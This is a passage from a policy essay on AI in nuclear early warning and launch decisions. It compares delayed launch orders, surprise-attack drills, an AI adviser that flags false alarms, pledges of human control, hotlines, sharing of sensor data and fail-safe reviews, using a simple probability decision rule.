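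He cites a review of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because China would be unlikely to publish such a request. The political argument is much stronger, and it fits Xi's reluctance to let anyone else order a launch.

Singer expects AI to make war between people more likely through arms races, faster weapons and misjudgement, which he says deepfakes and chatbots' false statements can cause. He therefore agrees with Slovic and Lin about much of the danger and differs mainly in emphasis. He wants researchers and governments to spend less effort on keeping AI away from the launch decision. He would rather regulate manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which he thinks could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. That estimate may be right for a country that relies on radar, but infrared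 satellites could still detect the rocket that launches such a missile.

The ship incident fits his argument. A person chose to ask the chatbot and sent out its answer, other people planned the boarding, and officials stopped it. People also make deadly intelligence errors without AI. In February 2026 an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school, and critics blamed AI for more than 150 deaths. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that sources familiar with the campaign blamed people instead. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that military computer systems did not share data. Software that searched every note might have prevented the strike.

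But the incident weakens Singer's argument that leaders are too confident in themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. The officials who planned the boarding did not have to make that choice, because the chatbot's conclusion reached them as an ordinary report from a human analyst. No law or summit agreement on who may launch nuclear weapons would have prevented this, and there was a human in the loop at every step. A closer check of where the report had come from stopped the operation, but CNN's story does not explain what prompted that check.

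## Proposals to make either error rarer or less costly

Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship in time, but a president may have no chance to check a missile warning so closely. Some proposals would make it safer to wait, which reduces *M* in the decision rule. Others would improve the evidence, so that the president has a more accurate estimate of *p*, the probability that the attack is real, when making the decision.

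### An order the president can cancel

In *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues proposed replacing launch under attack with "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a retaliatory strike that would begin only after a delay. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the forces would already have their instructions.

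The president could also choose which forces to prepare, for example readying the submarines and land-based missiles but keeping the bombers on the ground, since bombers taking off could alarm the other side. If surer of the attack, the president could send up the bombers too.

The loss from waiting consists of the weapons that the attack destroys and the risk that nobody will be left to order retaliation. A delayed order removes that risk but not the loss of weapons. It also reduces *F*, the loss from a mistaken launch order, because the president could cancel most mistaken orders in time.

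Suppose, as before, that *F* is 100 and *M* is 60 for a country with a fragile arsenal, with 20 of that 60 for the loss of weapons and 40 for the loss of command. Suppose also that 1 in 100 attempts to cancel an order fails. The leader should then issue a delayed order if the chance of a real attack is above about 2%, and launch at once only if it is above 83%. Without the option of a delayed order, the threshold for launching was 63%.

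| Chance that the attack is real | Choice without delayed orders | Chance of a mistaken launch | Choice with delayed orders | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Wait | 0% | Delayed order | 0.5% |
| 70% | Launch | 30% | Delayed order | 0.3% |
| 89% | Launch | 11% | Launch at once | 11% |

At 70%, the delayed order is a large improvement. At 49%, it adds a small risk, because a leader who would have waited now issues an order that might be impossible to cancel. At 89%, it makes no difference as long as the leader can still launch at once. Falcone and colleagues want the president to give up the option to launch at once. This would cut the chance of a mistaken launch at 89% to about 0.1%, but if the attack was real, the country would lose the weapons it had not fired. They think the United States can accept that loss, citing simulations in which hundreds of its silo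 missiles survive.

They acknowledge that an enemy might feed convincing false signals into several warning systems, wait for the president to issue the order, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that the delay would give officers time to find another way to send the cancellation, and that no real weapons would have damaged the back-up links. This answer is reasonable if the enemy is a small group of hackers, but less reassuring if it is a state that can jam several links at once.

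A safer version would let the order take effect only after a nuclear explosion on American territory. Soviet officers at the reserve command post had to meet a similar condition. American satellites already carry sensors that detect the light, electromagnetic pulse and radiation from a nuclear explosion, and these sensors very rarely give a false alarm, according to *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by the naval officer Frank Nuño and the nuclear scientist Vaughn Standley. But the condition could lead to a missed attack. If the ground software needs several sensors to agree before it reports an explosion, it will report fewer real ones, a problem that insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome".

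### Training for a surprise attack

Nuño and Standley worried instead that officers would not believe a real warning. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. They checked their equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft to headquarters, which told them the planes were friendly. Minutes later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

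Nuño and Standley think modern officers might also disbelieve a real attack. Planners script nuclear exercises months ahead, and the imaginary crisis usually builds slowly, so crews rarely practise for a surprise attack. An enemy could exploit their disbelief, for instance by persuading them that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteor. Nuño and Standley want commanders to run unannounced drills that combine a simulated strike with cyberattacks and false information.

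Their article, published five years before the proposal for delayed orders, points to a problem with that proposal. If officers know the president can take time to decide, they may take longer to report. A delayed order protects command only if the president issues it before the first warheads land, so a slow report could defeat its purpose.

McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, replied that such training might bias procedures towards launching. McDonnell argued that the American government had not shown that a surprise attack was likely, and that no sensible enemy would attempt one while American submarines could destroy it in return. McDonnell wanted officials to compare the risks of a surprise attack and a mistaken launch, with evidence for both. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear on the fence of an air base nearly caused nuclear-armed fighters to take off.

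McDonnell is right about where the burden of proof lies, at least for a country with a secure arsenal. But the two sides are partly talking about different skills, because officers can practise reporting a warning quickly without practising a quick launch. The content of the drills also matters, because if every unannounced drill simulates a real attack, crews will learn to expect one whenever the alarm sounds. Including plenty of false alarms as well would give them practice at recognising both.

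### Using AI to look for evidence of a false alarm

Most military uses of AI in warning are meant to detect attacks sooner. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, instead proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alarm was false and present it to decision-makers. Engineers would train it on past false alerts. Sankaran thinks that existing systems already process data quickly, so more speed would add little, and that leaders lack help in questioning the result. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, complained that the warning system left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

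This proposal changes *p*. Suppose the adviser objects to 90% of false alarms and 5% of real attacks. In a crisis, two sensors that share some causes of error report an attack. In the earlier example, this meant an 89% chance that the attack was real.

| The adviser's response | Chance that the attack is real | Fragile arsenal (threshold 63%) | Secure arsenal (threshold 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 89% | Launch | Wait |
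| Objects | 32% | Wait | Wait |
| Does not object | 99% | Launch | Launch |

An objection from the adviser would stop the fragile country from launching, but in nearly a third of such cases the attack would be real. On a quiet day, only about 1 in 200 of its objections to the same alarm would be wrong. The adviser's objections are therefore least reliable when a leader would most want its help, even though its error rates have not changed.

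The bottom row may be more worrying. The secure country would have waited at 89%, but it launches when the adviser does not object. Software designed to prevent mistaken launches could therefore cause one, particularly if it had only re-examined the data that misled the sensors. Its failure to object would then provide no new evidence, and the true probability would still be 89%.

Software trained on past false alarms could learn what a false alarm looks like, but not how often a real attack looks the same. It might therefore dismiss a real attack. Sankaran does not discuss this danger, and nobody could measure it without real attacks to test the software on. An enemy that knew which false alarms were used in training could make the opening of its attack resemble one of them.

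The people Sankaran uses as models are also not equally good ones. Petrov had evidence for his doubts, but it would be hard to build an algorithm from Leonard Perroots's decision not to recommend a higher American alert during Able Archer, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

A partial answer is for the software to give officers facts they can check, without a verdict. In June 1980 it could have shown that the missile counts differed between command posts and that no sensor had detected a launch. An officer could have confirmed both in seconds. Governments could also decide in advance that the software's objection may delay a launch but may not cancel precautions, and that the absence of an objection never counts as evidence of an attack. With those limits, a country with a secure arsenal would risk little by using such software.

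### Keeping humans in control

A promise of human control guarantees only that a person compares *p* with the threshold, and does not change any number in the decision rule. Governments have found this proposal the easiest to endorse, but the texts they have endorsed differ in how much they cover.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed "the need to consider carefully the potential risks" of AI, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The statement appears in each government's account of the meeting. It is not a treaty and provides no way to check whether either country keeps to it.

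In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later administration could drop this policy without asking Congress. Congress's policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards sets an aim without prescribing how to meet it. In 2023 members of both houses introduced a stricter bill, which would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

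Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026, and Putin joined them for a three-way meeting in November. Officials have since described more agreement than the published texts contain.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in an official's account |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi, Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on AI; a channel for AI incidents; a plan for a military memorandum on crisis communication | – |
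| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November | In China's account, Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control | An agreement that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen, 19 November | A joint declaration that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks | – |

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports the September commitments. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the AI safety channel and faster work on military crisis communication. None of these commitments concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons. The two armed forces had not yet concluded their memorandum but promised to do so "as soon as possible".

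The supposed November agreement rests on an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Software that sorts missile warnings might fall under the first, broader promise but not the second. China's version, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military or nuclear decisions and presents human control as something Xi called for. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

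In their joint declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders set no date for their dialogue on nuclear risks and made no arms-control commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

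Even a binding agreement on human control would leave a large gap in protection, because the person who makes the final decision relies on what other people and machines have already concluded. In the example of the overrated satellite, officials believed the chance of an attack was 83% when it was actually 5%. A leader with a fragile arsenal who applied the rule perfectly would have launched without breaking the country's promise of human control.

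Falcone and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a fictional sergeant at an American warning base in 2028. New software has detected a missile, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to report but can no longer see the raw sensor data. The sergeant is in the loop but cannot judge whether the software is right. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues more generally that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, and that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments or have too little time to decide without them.

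Defenders of the principle can reply that the American wording covers "informing" a decision as well as making it. France, Britain and the United States used similar wording in a joint paper in 2022. But Su and colleagues found that no government had fully specified which actions the wording covers. A useful definition would require, for example, that officers can see each sensor's data separately and have enough time to compare them.

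Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons also oppose a promise of human control over these weapons, because they fear it would make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. The United States left the principle of human control out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it was seeking other countries' support.

The promise is still worth having because it would rule out the kind of automated threat that British MPs considered in the experiment described earlier. Russia has not taken an official position. In 2024 the commander of its missile forces said only that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical".

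### Sharing information with the other side

A country knows what it has launched, so it can often tell its rival that an alarm is false. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. In 1976 they agreed on how to send urgent nuclear messages, and in 1988 they promised to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

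Advance notice of a launch changes *p* by making the signal less surprising. If Russia has announced a test from a particular place, an American satellite should detect a plume there whether or not an attack is coming, so the likelihood ratio of that detection falls to about one. The main practical weakness is that a notice does nothing unless it reaches the people watching the screens, as the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 showed.

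An attacker could announce a missile test to hide the start of an attack. This would be a poor way to conceal hundreds of missiles, because only the announced one would match the notice. It might work better against a country whose arsenal a few missiles could cripple, so that country has more reason to be suspicious.

Messages sent after an alarm are harder to trust. If a government would send a denial in 95% of false alarms, and an attacker would send the same denial in 80% of real attacks, the denial would lower a 50% chance of attack only to about 46% (a likelihood ratio of 0.84). A hotline is more useful if the caller can offer information the other side can check, such as the flight path of a stray missile.

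Shared sensor data would be better evidence that no attack is under way than a denial from the other side. In 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data from their warning systems. It never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability. Russia's satellites were failing at the time, so American data could have helped Russian officers reject a false radar alarm. But they would have had to trust data from the country they suspected of attacking, and in a crisis they might have taken a break in the feed as a sign of war.

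Nuño and Standley suggest that the United States could share some data without a joint centre if it stopped encrypting the data from its sensors that detect nuclear explosions. These sensors are on GPS satellites, which broadcast to the whole world, so anyone with a suitable receiver could then find out whether a nuclear weapon had exploded and where. In a crisis between India and Pakistan, this might stop either government from mistaking a power cut caused by a solar storm for the effect of a nuclear weapon.

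The data would arrive too late for a country that wanted to launch before impact, but would help one that was prepared to wait. An enemy of the United States could also use the data to see which of its own weapons had exploded. Nuño and Standley think the benefits far outweigh the disadvantages, and argue that an enemy that could see the damage it had suffered might decide to stop fighting.

### Reviewing safeguards before they fail

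In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, called for new fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear forces and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It wants the reviews to cover AI, because older ones assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. It also says that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

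A review makes *p* more accurate by finding errors that affect several sensors at once. In the earlier example of two sensors with some shared errors, removing the shared causes would eliminate most false alarms without increasing missed attacks, which changing the threshold could not do. A careful review before June 1980 might have revealed that NORAD's test messages looked like real attack warnings.

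Reviewers can also miss faults. Tests failed to reproduce the one behind the false attack of November 1979, and AI software may change soon after a review ends. Rivals cannot see the results, so a review does little to calm them. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states that already cooperate could develop common methods for assessing AI risks, much as some did with the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without permission.

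The secrecy, however, means a government can carry out a review without revealing anything to its enemies or waiting for them to agree. It could also repeat the review with each major software change, at far less cost than building new submarines.

### What a state with a fragile arsenal could accept

Delayed retaliation is the hardest proposal to accept. It preserves the order to retaliate but not the weapons, so it offers little to a government that expects to lose most of its weapons. It might suit a state whose main fear is losing its leader. North Korea's law already provides for retaliation if an attack endangers the command system. Requiring a nuclear explosion before retaliating would make a mistake much less likely, but Kim Jong Un would probably refuse that condition because South Korea plans to attack the North's leadership with conventional weapons.

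An AI adviser would also be riskier for such a state, which might lose most of its arsenal if the adviser wrongly dismissed a real attack. India, Pakistan and North Korea have few sensors whose data it could examine, and they cannot launch in time anyway. They could more safely use an AI adviser to question reports that an enemy is preparing to attack, because they might have days to check its objections.

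In 2024, Pakistan endorsed an international document that calls for "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. This is an easy promise to make. It suits rulers like Xi and Kim, who want to keep the decision for themselves, so it may not change much.

Sharing information is acceptable only if it does not help an enemy find the weapons. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A country can conduct a fail-safe review without sharing information or joining talks, but an independent review requires people who can safely criticise the armed forces, and North Korea probably has no such people.

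Launch notices reveal little, because the rival would probably detect the launch anyway. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce their ballistic missile tests in advance. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos that landed in Pakistan in 2022. Extending it to them would not have helped in that case, because India launched the missile by accident and could not have announced it in advance.
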